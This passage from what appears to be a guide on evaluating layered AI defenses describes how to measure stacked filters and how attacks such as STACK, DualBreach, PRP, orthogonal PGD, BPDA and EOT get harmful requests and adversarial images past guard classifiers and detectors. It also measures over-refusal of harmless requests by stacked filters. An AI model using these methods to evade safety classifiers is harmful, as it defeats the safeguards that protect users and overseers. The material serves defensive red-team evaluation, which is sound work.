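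The guard classifier's 3% bypass rate also depends on the attack. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote the request, got past the guard 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many tries. An estimate of the pipeline's strength based on the 3% figure would have overestimated its most important stage.

Correlations between stages can also mislead. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave 800 finished attack prompts to every stage, one of the text filters and one of the probes blocked none of them. With either stage in place, the model gave the same answers as with no defense, so the two stages' failures had a correlation of 1.00. This correlation arose because neither stage had any effect, but without the undefended model in the comparison, it could be mistaken for a deep shared weakness.

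It can also show that a stage that blocks many prompts adds little protection. On Llama-2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so attacks succeeded on almost the same prompts with or without it.

### False refusals of stacked stages

Legitimate requests have the opposite problem, since a single objection is enough to stop one. If two filters only accept or reject, and they refuse shares f₁ and f₂ of legitimate requests, then

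combined false refusal rate = f₁ + f₂ − (share that both refuse)

The more their mistakes overlap, the less the second filter costs. Overlap therefore weakens a pipeline against attacks but makes it more usable.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with 100 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. The undefended model refused 8% of them. For 60% of the requests, at least one of the seven stages refused when tested alone, so the predicted refusal rate for the whole pipeline was 60%. The assembled pipeline refused 83%, including all 60 requests that some stage had refused alone and 23 that no stage had. Without the guard classifier, the predicted rate was 56% and the actual rate was 82%.

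Two of the stages change what the model generates, which probably explains the extra refusals. The system prompt makes the model more cautious, and the voting stage then sends that model altered copies of the request. Testing each stage separately can't detect refusals that occur only when the stages are combined. So the earlier rule, that three filters stopping 2% each can stop at most 6% together, holds only for filters that don't change the request or the model's behavior.

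Ordinary users would see fewer refusals than this, because most harmless requests don't resemble harmful ones. To keep refusals low, the designers had set each adjustable threshold to block 1% of a general collection of instructions, but at that setting one probe blocked 26% of the harmless test requests. A threshold set on one kind of traffic may block a different share of another, so the company should measure refusals on its own mail, with every stage running.

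The six weaker stages together did worse than the guard classifier alone on both kinds of error. They let through 57% of attacks, compared with 3% for the classifier, and refused 82% of the harmless requests, compared with 26%.

### Counting how many layers a pair is worth

In the test of 1,119 agent actions described earlier, Yang also measured how far the misses of the rule layer and the model judges overlapped, and expressed the overlap between two stages as a number of layers. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers is the number of independent layers, each with the stages' typical miss rate, that would produce the observed joint miss rate:

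n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which is √(p₁p₂) for two stages. If the two rates multiply, the joint miss rate is g² and n is 2.

Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about six. They shared 29, or 5.2%, so the pair was equivalent to n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.32, independent layers. The second judge therefore added about a third of a layer. The rule layer missed 75 actions, more than either judge, but it shared only seven misses with one of them. That pair was equivalent to 2.06 independent layers.

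In these two examples, an action counts as caught if a stage passed it to a human. When Yang counted such actions as missed, pairs of judges came to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer with a judge to about 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. A DeepSeek model, tested on two of the three collections of actions, scored 1.26 to 1.34 when paired with each of the other judges.

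The score measures how much the stages' misses overlap, so a high score can go with poor protection. Two independent stages that each miss half of all attacks score a perfect 2 but let through 25%, while the two judges above score 1.32 and let through 5%. The score also rises when one stage is nearly useless. A blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions, yet it scored 1.91 to 1.97 when paired with a judge. These pairs would have scored 1.83 to 1.88 even with complete overlap, so Yang reports this minimum with every score.

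A stage's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it added. Yang extended the rule layer with patterns for cloud computing, which reduced its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the extra patterns caught no actions that any group of three judges had missed. The crude blocklist, despite its misses, caught two or three of the actions that each group missed.

No attacker in this study adapted to the stages, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. The judge alone would then have to catch it, whatever the pair had scored. The study also did not establish that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. It found no correlation between their failures in the pooled data, but a test for near-independence, with limits fixed in advance, failed because the estimates were too uncertain. On 558 risky commands collected by another team, the rule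 layer paired with a judge scored only about midway between what complete overlap and independence would predict.

### What removing a stage measures

An ablation removes one component and records how the score changes. Carlini and colleagues include ablations in their checklist for evaluating defenses, and they ask anyone who combines several techniques to argue why the combination is useful. Testers often run an ablation by repeating the same attacks on the smaller pipeline, which can badly misjudge a stage in either direction. In this invented example, the company attacks three versions of the office assistant with 100 goals:

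| Configuration | Success of old attack e-mails | Success of attacks optimized for that configuration |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 5% | 48% |
| Without the rule layer | 40% | 50% |
| Without the input classifier | 5% | 80% |

On the old e-mails, removing the rule layer raises the attack success rate by 35 percentage points, because many of them contain a phrase on its blocklist. An attacker writing new e-mails leaves the phrase out, so removing the layer then raises the rate by only 2 points. The input classifier looks redundant on the old e-mails because the rule layer already stops every one that the classifier would have caught. If the company dropped the classifier for that reason, the success rate of new attacks would rise by 32 points, from 48% to 80%.

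The seven-stage experiment shows both errors. One of its text filters flags passages to which the model assigns low probability. Harmful requests with a fixed string of odd characters added succeeded 32% of the time on the undefended model and never with this filter. Newly optimized prompts succeeded 74% of the time without the filter and 72% with it, a difference well within chance. Testing with plain harmful requests made the guard classifier look only slightly better than four other stages, since it reduced the success rate from 7% to 0% and they reduced it to 3%. Under optimized attacks, the classifier was the only stage that made a large difference.

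Removing one component can also understate its contribution when another stage blocks the same attacks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tests a defense for agents that operate a computer, running each attack once against the full system and once with a single component switched off. In four groups of tests, every attack succeeded without the component, so it had evidently been what stopped them. In the remaining groups, only 55% to 80% succeeded, because another check still blocked some attacks. If two stages catch exactly the same attacks, removing either one leaves the success rate unchanged, and a tester who removes only one at a time may wrongly conclude that neither is needed. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for ablations that remove combinations of components.

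It isn't always clear what removal means, either. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, examined BARBICAN, a gateway their group had built to check an agent's use of tools. Its early stages settle the clear cases and send borderline ones to a neural classifier. In a test with 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, the classifier received 7,453. Anyone who switches it off has to decide what happens to those prompts:

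| What happens to the borderline prompts | Final decisions that change |
|---|---|
| They go on as if allowed, subject to later checks | 674 |
| They stay unresolved, and the gateway blocks nearly all of them | 135 |
| The gateway treats them as malicious, its normal fallback | 12 |

Under the first definition, an ordinary ablation would attribute 673 caught attacks to the classifier. But Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also kept the classifier in place and replaced its answers with a constant. When the answer was always "harmless", the pipeline released 152 prompts that it would have blocked if the answer had always been "malicious". All 152 were attacks, so no classifier in that position could have done better than blocking everything it received. Substituting a much stronger classifier hardly changed the results.

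A survey of 19 layered defenses against prompt injection found that 16 measured their stages by removing or isolating them. Only one fully stated what happened to a stage's inputs when the stage was removed. The same question arises for the office assistant, whose human reviewer sees only refunds above $200. Without the reviewer, the company could pay all of those refunds or none of them, and an ablation report should state which it did. Replacing a stage's answers with a constant shows how much those answers can matter for a given set of inputs. It doesn't correct for old attacks, and the BARBICAN tests used a fixed set of attacks.

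### Attacking every configuration afresh

To find out what a stage contributes, the company has to attack each configuration as if it were the finished product. Let A(C) be the share of goals that an attacker achieves after optimizing against configuration C within a fixed budget. The value of stage i in pipeline P is then

value of i = A(P without i) − A(P)

In the invented example, this is 80% − 48% = 32 percentage points for the input classifier. Every configuration should face the same goals and budget, and an attacker with the same knowledge.

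The tester should also try each successful attack on the other configurations. If a stage only blocks content, any attack that beats the full pipeline will normally also beat the pipeline without that stage. So if the smaller pipeline appears stronger, the search for attacks against it was probably worse.

Alotaibi and Ahmed started each search against a defended model with prompts from the search against the undefended model, so the defended models faced more searching in total. This may be why attacks succeeded slightly more often with the cautious system prompt (75%) than with no defense (74%). The one-point difference is not evidence that the system prompt helps attackers.

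An ablation that removes a stage but leaves the other thresholds fixed can overstate that stage's value. Removing a stage usually lowers the false refusal rate, which leaves room to make the remaining filters stricter. Without its rule layer, the office assistant might be able to use a lower threshold for its input classifier and still refuse no more than 2% of legitimate mail. The company would probably deploy that stricter version, so it is the fairer comparison for the full pipeline.

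The main drawback is the time this takes. The company's specification allows 20 working days of specialists' time for one full attack. The company could remove five stages, namely the rule layer, two classifiers, the permission check and the reviewer. Removing each in turn means attacking six configurations, including the full pipeline, which would take 120 working days. Testing every combination would mean attacking 32 configurations. A small company could reasonably run these tests only for stages it is thinking of dropping, especially those that are expensive or refuse many legitimate requests. It should also use more than the 40 goals in its specification, because the rule layer's 2-point value is equivalent to less than one goal in 40.

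If the company only wants to know whether the office assistant is safe enough to deploy, it can attack the full pipeline and skip the ablations, which are for deciding which parts to keep.

### What layering still buys

Correlated misses reduce the benefit of a second stage but seldom remove it. On a fixed set of inputs, the second stage helps whenever it catches something the first one missed:

reduction in misses = p₁ × (1 − probability that the second stage misses, given that the first has missed)

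Suppose the company already has its input classifier, which misses 100 of the 1,000 attack e-mails. Adding the rule layer catches 80 of those 100 if the two layers' misses are independent, but only 20 if ρ is 0.5. Even 20 may be worth catching, because the rules cost almost nothing to run.

The measured gains from adding stages vary just as widely. In Yang's data, adding the rule layer reduced one judge's misses from 59 to seven, but the test actions were written without the rules in mind. Under adaptive attack on Vicuna, adding the six weaker stages to the best one lowered the attack success rate by only 7.4 points. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to the attacker. Still, the larger gain comes from the easier test, which a company is more likely to run.

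Layers can also slow an attack without preventing it, as MetaSecAlign did behind PIGuard. This delay provides little protection for the office assistant, where the attacker can very easily try again.

Yang recommends looking for an additional stage that works by a different mechanism from the existing ones, then measuring the assembled pipeline. In the office assistant, a second language model reading the same e-mail would probably miss much of what the first one misses, but the permission check doesn't depend on the e-mail's wording.

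## Building one attack against the whole pipeline

To measure the assembled office assistant, the company has to look for single e-mails that pass every stage and still get the attacker what they want. This is a constrained search, in which the attacker tries to reach a goal while meeting several conditions. In the earlier notation, the attacker needs a text q for which

H(q₀, m(q)) ≥ h, with R(q) = 1, f(q) < s and g(m(q)) < t

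H is the grader's score for how well the output serves the original request q₀, and h is the lowest score that counts as success. The permission check adds the condition that the proposed action m(q) must be allowed to run.

An attack on an image classifier alone must only keep the change to the picture within a limit, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does this by moving the picture back inside the limit. When there is also a detector, the attack must also meet a nonlinear condition, which ordinary gradient descent can't enforce this way, as Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. The attacker has to build that condition into the search, and doing this poorly can make a weak defense look strong.

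### How a weighted sum stalls

The traditional method is to add the objectives together and lower the total:

total = L(x) + λ·D(x)

L is low when the input x achieves the attacker's goal, D is low when the detector classifies x as harmless, and λ sets how much weight D gets.

Suppose an attacker has ten units of effort for rewriting an e-mail to the office assistant. They spend a units on making the planted instruction persuasive and b units on making the e-mail look ordinary. The model obeys if a is at least 6, and the input classifier passes the e-mail if b is at least 3. A working attack exists, because 6 + 3 is less than 10. Extra effort of either kind has diminishing returns, so let L = −√a and D = −√b. The lowest total is then at

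a = 10 / (1 + λ²) and b = 10λ² / (1 + λ²)

| Weight λ | Persuasion a (needs 6) | Disguise b (needs 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | The classifier blocks the e-mail |
| 0.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 | The attack works |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | The e-mail passes, but the model ignores the instruction |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | The e-mail passes, but the model ignores the instruction |

At λ = 1 the search stalls at an even split, with two more units of disguise than the classifier requires and one unit too few of persuasion, because moving effort from disguise to persuasion no longer improves the total. The search finds the attack only at weights between about 0.65 and 0.82, so a tester who tried 0.1, 1 and 10 would see three failures and might report an attack success rate of 0%. Another goal might need 4 units of persuasion and 5 of disguise, which takes a weight between 1 and about 1.22, so no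 single weight would work for both goals.

Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, meaning that the attack does more than it needs to meet one condition while another remains unmet. They add that the best weight can change during a single search, so a weight that works well at the end may prevent the search from getting started.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) presents a defense for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and attacks it with a weighted sum. With no weight on the detector, the defended model kept 39.6% accuracy. A weight of 0.1 lowered this to 27.2%, but a weight of 1 raised it to 34.7%. Accuracy without the defense also rose, from 0.3% at a weight of 0.1 to 2.6% at a weight of 1, which suggests that the heavier weight weakened the attack. The lowest defended accuracy, 27.2%, is the best estimate of the defense's strength, and a better search might lower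 it further.

### Working on the worst stage

An attacker can instead work on whichever condition the current text is furthest from meeting. In the example, this means comparing a/6 with b/3 and always raising the lower one. The search ends with 6.7 units of persuasion and 3.3 of disguise, which meets both requirements, and the attacker never has to guess a weight. The scores must be on comparable scales, so the example divides each by its requirement.

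Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, developed a smoother version for attacking several targets with one input. Each of K targets has a loss Fᵢ, which is low when the attack on it succeeds, and a weight wᵢ. The weights add up to 1 and change during the search:

min over x of max over w of [ Σ wᵢFᵢ(x) − (γ/2)·‖w − 1/K‖² ]

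If γ is zero, all the weight goes to the worst target, which makes the search unstable. If γ is very large, the weights stay equal and the search only improves the average. Wang and colleagues use a value in between and alternate one step on the picture with one step on the weights. On CIFAR-10, this improved on ordinary PGD by an average of 9% to 35%, depending on the task. The weights also indicate which target is hardest to fool, so a tester could use them to find the stage that contributes most to the defense. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) adapts the idea for attackers who can only send queries.

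### Steps that don't undo one another

Bryniarski and colleagues drop the sum. In their selective method, the attacker lowers L until the classifier gives the chosen wrong label, then lowers D, and returns to L if the classifier stops giving that label. The attacker does no further work on a condition while it is met. In the e-mail example, the attacker would use 6 units for persuasion and 3 for disguise, leaving one unused.

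This can still work poorly if progress against one component undoes progress against the other. Suppose the best small step against the classifier gains 1 unit there but loses 0.8 against the detector, and the best step against the detector does the reverse. After one step of each, the attacker has gained only 0.2 against each component.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent removes the conflicting part of each step. Until the classifier gives the chosen label, the attacker moves against the direction

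∇L − (∇L·∇D / ‖∇D‖²)·∇D

and afterwards against

∇D − (∇D·∇L / ‖∇L‖²)·∇L

where ∇ marks a gradient. Subtracting the second term leaves a step at right angles to the other objective's gradient, so a small step hardly changes that objective. In the numerical example, each step now gains only 0.36 on its own objective but loses nothing on the other. A pair of steps therefore gains 0.36 on both, almost twice as much as before.

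Bryniarski and colleagues tried the two methods on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the share of attacks that made the classifier choose a randomly selected wrong label without the detector flagging the picture. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.01, and the detection threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary pictures.

| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
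|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | Not run | 98.8% |

With changes of up to 0.031, every attack they ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. The steganalysis result is less direct than the others, because they rebuilt that detector in a simplified form that has gradients.

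The orthogonal method did much worse than the selective one against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller limit. A tester who ran only the orthogonal attack would have concluded that the detector stops over 60% of attacks, but it stopped only 17% of the selective ones. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly to future defenses.

### Why blocked candidates are worth keeping

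Many stages in a language-model pipeline provide no gradient, so the attacker often has to compare finished candidates. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed used a genetic search, which keeps a population of prompts and combines and alters the better ones to make each new generation. The search ranked any prompt that passed the filters above any that did not, and within each group it ranked prompts higher if they came closer to eliciting a harmful answer.

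Blocked prompts kept their scores and could still contribute to the next generation, although the search could only return a prompt that passed. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that deleting blocked prompts would make the population collapse early against a strict filter and understate what an attacker can achieve. Suppose a filter admits 2% of early candidates, independently of one another, and the population is 24, as it was in their search. The chance that none passes is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%. A search that deletes blocked candidates would then have none left, and the tester would record a success for the filter. A search that keeps them can still revise them, and a persuasive prompt may need to lose only one sentence to pass.

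Ranking feasibility first can also weaken the search, since mild prompts that pass may displace more promising ones that are blocked. A tester can guard against this by reserving some places for the best blocked prompts.

The stages also differ in how much compute they need. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the text filters and the probes on every candidate in every generation. The guard classifier needed too much compute for that, so they ran it only after every several generations, on one batch of the most promising unchecked prompts for each goal. The guard classified both the prompt and the model's answer, and they made the final choice only from prompts that had passed. For the two stages that change the model's answers, they included the effect in the score that the search optimized.

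Checking in rounds saves computation but gives the search little guidance on getting past the guard. This may partly explain why the genetic search got past it less often than the rewriting attack did.

### Defeating the stages in turn

An output classifier makes a joint search harder because it scores the finished reply, which the model writes by choosing one token at a time. These choices are discrete, so gradients can't pass from the classifier's score back to the prompt. *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by splitting the attack in two. It first searches for a text that makes the output classifier accept almost any reply containing it, then arranges the prompt so that the model will include that text in its reply.

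On the open model Vicuna-33B, an existing gradient attack succeeded 90% of the time with no classifier and 14% to 16% of the time with either of two classifiers in place. Adding PRP to the attack raised its success rate against those classifiers to between 55% and 73%. But PRP does nothing to get past an input classifier.

McKenzie and colleagues extended the approach to pipelines with a classifier on each side of the model. They call the attack STACK, short for "staged attack". Their strongest pipeline protected Qwen3-14B with two classifiers, each made by prompting Gemma 2, another open model, with instructions and a few examples. The test requests came from ClearHarm, a collection of requests for help with weapons that leaves out questions with plausible innocent uses.

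Their strongest ordinary attack was PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion techniques and had 40 tries at each one. It succeeded on 99% of the ClearHarm requests against the undefended model and on none against the pipeline. STACK uses PAP as one of its parts:

1. PAP rewrites the request so that the model will answer it.
2. A search finds a text that gets many different requests past the input classifier. The attacker sees only whether the classifier accepts each request, but can compare candidate texts by how many of 16 sampled requests they get through.
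3. Another search finds a text that gets replies past the output classifier. As in PRP, the model has to include this text in its reply.
4. The attacker combines the parts into one prompt and tests it on the whole pipeline.

The input classifier has to come before the output classifier, because a blocked request never produces a reply to test. In the third step, McKenzie and colleagues also counted a candidate as a failure if it made the input classifier block the request, so the search in that step accounted for one earlier stage.

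The combined attack succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests. For one of these requests, PAP alone scored 0.9998 on the input classifier (threshold about 0.047) and 0.9964 on the output classifier (threshold about 0.011). The staged version scored 0.014 and 0.002, below both thresholds.

Dozens of searches with different random starts produced four finished combinations, the best of which had the 71% success rate. Reporting the best result is fair as long as the computing time includes the failed searches. All the searches together took 507 hours on H100 graphics processors, including about 436 hours on the output classifier, where every test requires the model to write a reply. When McKenzie and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and a broader set of requests, the success rate stayed above 30% in every case.

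### Interference between the parts

STACK did worse than PAP alone on the undefended model. The texts that defeat the classifiers can distract the model, which then gives a less helpful answer or goes off topic. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to how they optimized each part greedily, largely ignoring its effect on the others.

The best staged attack worked nearly as often with the classifiers in place as without them, so they blocked few of its attempts. Most of the drop from 99% to 71% came from adding the disguises, which made the attack less effective even when no classifier blocked it. An attack that also tried to preserve the quality of the answer, as McKenzie and colleagues suggest, might recover some of this loss. Both scores above were well below their thresholds, so a less disruptive text might still have passed.

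Combined attacks don't always interfere with each other. In experiments by Mangaokar and colleagues, PAP alone succeeded 66% of the time on an undefended Llama 2 model, while PAP with PRP succeeded 74% to 76% of the time when an output classifier guarded the model. The added text apparently made the model more compliant.

A tester can measure interference by also running the finished attack on the undefended model. If the attack fails there too, the added stages may have little to do with its failure against the pipeline.

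### Transfer from a substitute pipeline

An attacker who sees only the final result can't tell which part of a staged attack needs work. They can instead build a substitute pipeline, develop the attack there, and send the finished version to the real target. McKenzie and colleagues built their substitute from Qwen3 classifiers with much simpler instructions than the target's. They could read the substitute's scores, which made the search faster. The search took 15 GPU-hours and cost about $30, and the resulting attack succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests.

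Such an attack is also harder to notice, because the target receives only the 40 rewritten versions of each request. But unlike the 71% attack, this one relied on text that fooled the output classifier only at the end of a reply. A classifier that checks the reply as the model writes it would reach the harmful part first, so McKenzie and colleagues expect the transferred attack to fail against it.

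Tests of whether an attack transfers to other guards need a control, which is how often the original requests pass those guards. *DualBreach* (Huang, Xiu and colleagues, 2025) optimized prompts against Llama Guard 3, Meta's open guard classifier, and tried them on four other guards. In one set of 100 requests, every optimized prompt passed three of the four, and 43% passed the fourth, Google's moderation service. But 46% of the original requests had passed Google's service without any attack, so the 43% is not evidence that the attack transferred to it.

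### Optimizing against the guard and the model together

DualBreach is a joint attack. In each round it takes one gradient step that lowers a guard's score, then another that makes a local model more likely to comply and less likely to refuse. Either step can undo the other's progress. If the attacker can't see inside the real guard, they train an imitation on its responses.

Against GPT-4 behind Llama Guard 3, DualBreach succeeded on an average of 93.67% of requests, versus 88.33% for PAP. It needed 1.77 queries per success, about half as many as PAP. But joint optimization contributed little to these results. DualBreach starts from prompts that a language model wrote to look harmless while drawing out the answer the attacker wants. When the attacker had one try per request, the original requests succeeded 5.7% of the time, the starting prompts 56.3%, and the full method 60.7%.

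These figures don't show that joint attacks are stronger than staged ones. Llama Guard 3 was easier to get past than the Gemma classifiers. In the tests by McKenzie and colleagues, PAP alone succeeded on 77% of the ClearHarm requests against a pipeline that used Llama Guard 3. The success criteria also differ. McKenzie and colleagues required full marks, while Huang and colleagues required 0.7 out of 1 and gave half of the grade for avoiding refusal words, so a reply without such words needed only 0.4 out of 1 for its content.

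Joint attacks sometimes fail. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) optimized attacks through a detector that reads a model's internal activity. On Falcon-Mamba, which has an unusual architecture, the detector flagged all 100 attacked prompts, and the attack success rate was 1%, compared with 15% without the detector. On a transformer, the standard architecture, the same attack lowered the detector's score and weakened the protection. How well a detector works on one model is therefore a poor guide to how well the same type of detector will work on another.

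### Choosing an attack

The choice depends mainly on what the tester can observe:

| Access | Attack to build | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or gradients from every stage, or from faithful copies | Joint | Badly combined objectives can stall the search |
| Accept-or-reject results, with the blocking stage visible | Staged | Many queries, and interference between the parts |
| Only the final result | Transfer from a substitute | A failure may only mean that the substitute was a poor match |

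Access often differs between stages, so one test may need all three methods. A joint search suits the stages that read the input directly, and staging helps with the output classifier, because gradients can't pass through the model's reply. A transfer attack costs only about $30, so it is worth trying first in any case, and its best texts can be starting points for the more expensive searches.

The office assistant's specification allows 500 e-mails per goal, or 20,000 for all 40 goals. With the settings McKenzie and colleagues published, one search against the input classifier tries 16 candidates on 16 requests in each of 1,024 rounds. That is about 262,000 queries, 13 times the total e-mail limit. The company's testers should therefore run a joint search against their own copies of the rule layer and the input classifier, and save the e-mails for tests that involve the model, the permission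 check and the reviewer.

Evaluators should also include the best ordinary attack, and count a goal as achieved if any of the methods works within the shared budget. Otherwise, a poorly built pipeline-aware attack could give the company a better score than the ordinary attack would.

### What the remaining protection is worth

The classifiers in STACK provided some protection. They stopped the ordinary attack completely, and they reduced the best attack's success rate from 99% to 71%, or to 33% when the attacker had to rely on a substitute. They also forced the attacker to run a long search. But this protection is much weaker than the ordinary attack's 0% success rate would suggest.

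Most of the effort also goes into the first attack, because the texts that fool the classifiers work on many different requests and the attacker can reuse them until the developer changes the classifiers. It is uncertain how far the percentages apply to commercial systems. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) note in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that their models were probably much smaller than commercial ones and that their tests used English requests and focused on weapons.

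For the office assistant, the value of this protection depends on how much an attacker can gain by repeating the attack. Someone who wants one undeserved refund is unlikely to pay roughly $1,000 for the computing STACK required. But refunds of up to $200 don't go to the reviewer, so five $200 refunds would cover that cost.

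## Searching through components that give no gradient

An attacker running a search needs to know whether the latest change helped, and many stages don't show this. The office assistant's rule layer only admits or blocks an e-mail. Other pipelines compress or paraphrase their input, make random choices, or use a moderation service on another company's servers. Attackers have a technique for each of these obstacles, but applying it badly can make a weak stage look strong.

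| Obstacle | Technique | Common cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold | Follow the score behind the threshold, or search along the line where the answer flips | An earlier step erases the attacker's edits |
| Discrete transformation, such as compression or paraphrase | Run the real step, but calculate the gradient through a smooth substitute | The substitute behaves unlike the real step |
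| Randomness | Average over many random draws | Too few draws |
| Remote stage that returns only "allow" or "block" | Search by trial, or train a local imitation | Nearly every answer is "block" |

For hand-written rules, testers can often avoid the search altogether by reading the code.

### A smooth substitute for a discrete step

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for steps such as rounding and compression. Suppose a discrete step g prepares the input x for a network, and f is the attacker's objective, calculated from the network's output. The attacker does the following:

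1. Run x through the real step to get g(x), then through the network to get f(g(x)).
2. Calculate how f would change if g(x) changed slightly. The network is smooth, so this slope exists.
3. Multiply it by the slope of a smooth function s that roughly imitates g, because the true slope of g is zero or undefined.
4. Move x a little in the direction that improves f, and repeat.

In symbols, for a single number x,

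slope of f(g(x)) ≈ f′(g(x)) · s′(x)

If g changes its input only slightly, as rounding does, the attacker can use s(x) = x, which has a slope of 1.

In a one-pixel example, the defense rounds the pixel's value x to one decimal place, and the classifier makes an error if it receives 0.74 or more. The pixel starts at x = 0.63, and the attacker may change x by up to 0.15. To push the value upward, the attacker lowers f(z) = (z − 1)², where z is the rounded value. The slope of f is 2(z − 1), and each step subtracts 0.05 times that slope from x.

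| Pixel x | Rounded value z | Slope of f at z | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.73 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.76 |
| 0.76 | 0.8 | | The classifier makes an error |

The true slope of the rounding step is zero, so using it would have left the pixel at 0.63. The substitute slope keeps the pixel moving, even during the three steps in which the rounded value stays at 0.7.

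The attacker still needs the real rounding in the forward pass. A search that ignored rounding and looked for the smallest change would stop at 0.74, which the defense rounds down to a harmless 0.7. In *Obfuscated Gradients*, attacks that used the substitute in both passes failed completely against PixelDefend and were many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

BPDA broke both defenses when used correctly. For thermometer encoding, the substitute was a ramp that rises gradually where each digit of the encoding jumps from 0 to 1. The PixelDefend paper had dismissed an attack through the whole defense as too difficult and too computationally demanding, and reported 46% accuracy, but BPDA reduced that to 9%. BPDA was less successful against Defense-GAN, failing on more than half of the images.

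A stage that paraphrases e-mails is harder to imitate. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the wording, so the gradient for a word in the paraphrase may be a poor guide to changing any word in the original. The attacker will usually do better by running complete e-mails through the real paraphraser and comparing the results.

### When the substitute is a poor match

BPDA can also fail on images. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) re-examined BaRT, a defense that applies a random series of changes to each picture, such as cropping, blurring and compression. BaRT's designers had tested it with BPDA, using small neural networks as substitutes for the changes. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense and attacked it with different gradients. The table shows the accuracy that remained on a ten-class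 subset of ImageNet, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Gradient | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 smooth ones |
|---|---|---|
| Trained substitutes for most transformations | 52% | 65% |
| Identity, s(x) = x | 36% | 41% |
| Exact where available, substitutes elsewhere | 25% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26% |

The trained substitutes did worse than treating each transformation as the identity, as if it left the picture unchanged. One reason is that each pixel of a substitute's output could depend only on pixels fewer than 11 places away, while cropping can move part of a picture much farther. The attack also passed gradients through several substitutes in a row, so one bad substitute could ruin the result. Testers should use exact gradients wherever they exist and check that a trained substitute at least does better than the identity.

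Exact gradients can take a lot of memory, which has been a problem with purification defenses. These use a generative model to clean each picture in many small steps before classifying it. *ADBM* (2024) describes several attempts to test one such defense, DiffPure. DiffPure's designers approximated the gradient with a method that later researchers found flawed. One group then used a better approximation. Another calculated the full gradient, but with too few search steps or random draws. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) gets the exact gradient by recalculating each cleaning step when it is needed, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

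*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how misleading a substitute network can be when testing this type of defense. An attack that used one left a purified classifier with 69% accuracy, higher than without the attack. The researchers then calculated the full gradient through a weaker version of the defense, with only nine cleaning steps, and estimated its worst-case accuracy at 14.1%. The two versions differ, so the gap doesn't reflect gradient quality alone, but an attack that raises accuracy has clearly failed. The full-gradient attack ran for two days on two A100 graphics processors.

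### Averaging over random choices

If a defense makes random choices, a change that works under one choice may fail under the next. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed optimizing the average result instead, a method they call expectation over transformation (EOT). Let t be a random transformation and f the attacker's objective. The attacker looks for a picture x′ that maximizes

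E[f(t(x′))], the average over random draws of t

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws n transformations at each step and uses

gradient ≈ (1/n) · [∇f(t₁(x′)) + … + ∇f(tₙ(x′))]

Suppose a defense crops each picture in one of four ways, chosen at random, and the attacker is comparing two changes to a picture. The table shows the wrong label's score minus the right label's, so the attack works when the number is positive.

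| | Crop 1 | Crop 2 | Crop 3 | Crop 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | +5 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −0.25 |
| Change B | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |

An attacker who saw only crop 1 would choose A, which works one time in four. If they averaged over the crops, they would choose B, which works three times in four.

The method was originally meant for physical objects, which a camera sees under changing angles and light. Its inventors 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and took 100 photographs of it. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them and a turtle in two. They also altered 1,000 pictures and tested each under 1,000 newly drawn transformations. On average, the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen 96.4% of the time. Testing on new transformations matters because a picture may fool the classifier only under the ones used to make it.

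*Obfuscated Gradients* used EOT, the averaging attack, to defeat random resizing, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. EOT with 10 draws per step also defeated stochastic activation pruning, which its designers had tested with a single gradient step. Another defense was both random and discrete because it deleted pixels at random and rebuilt the picture, so the paper combined EOT with BPDA. The defense's designers had reported over 60% accuracy for their strongest versions, and the combined attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

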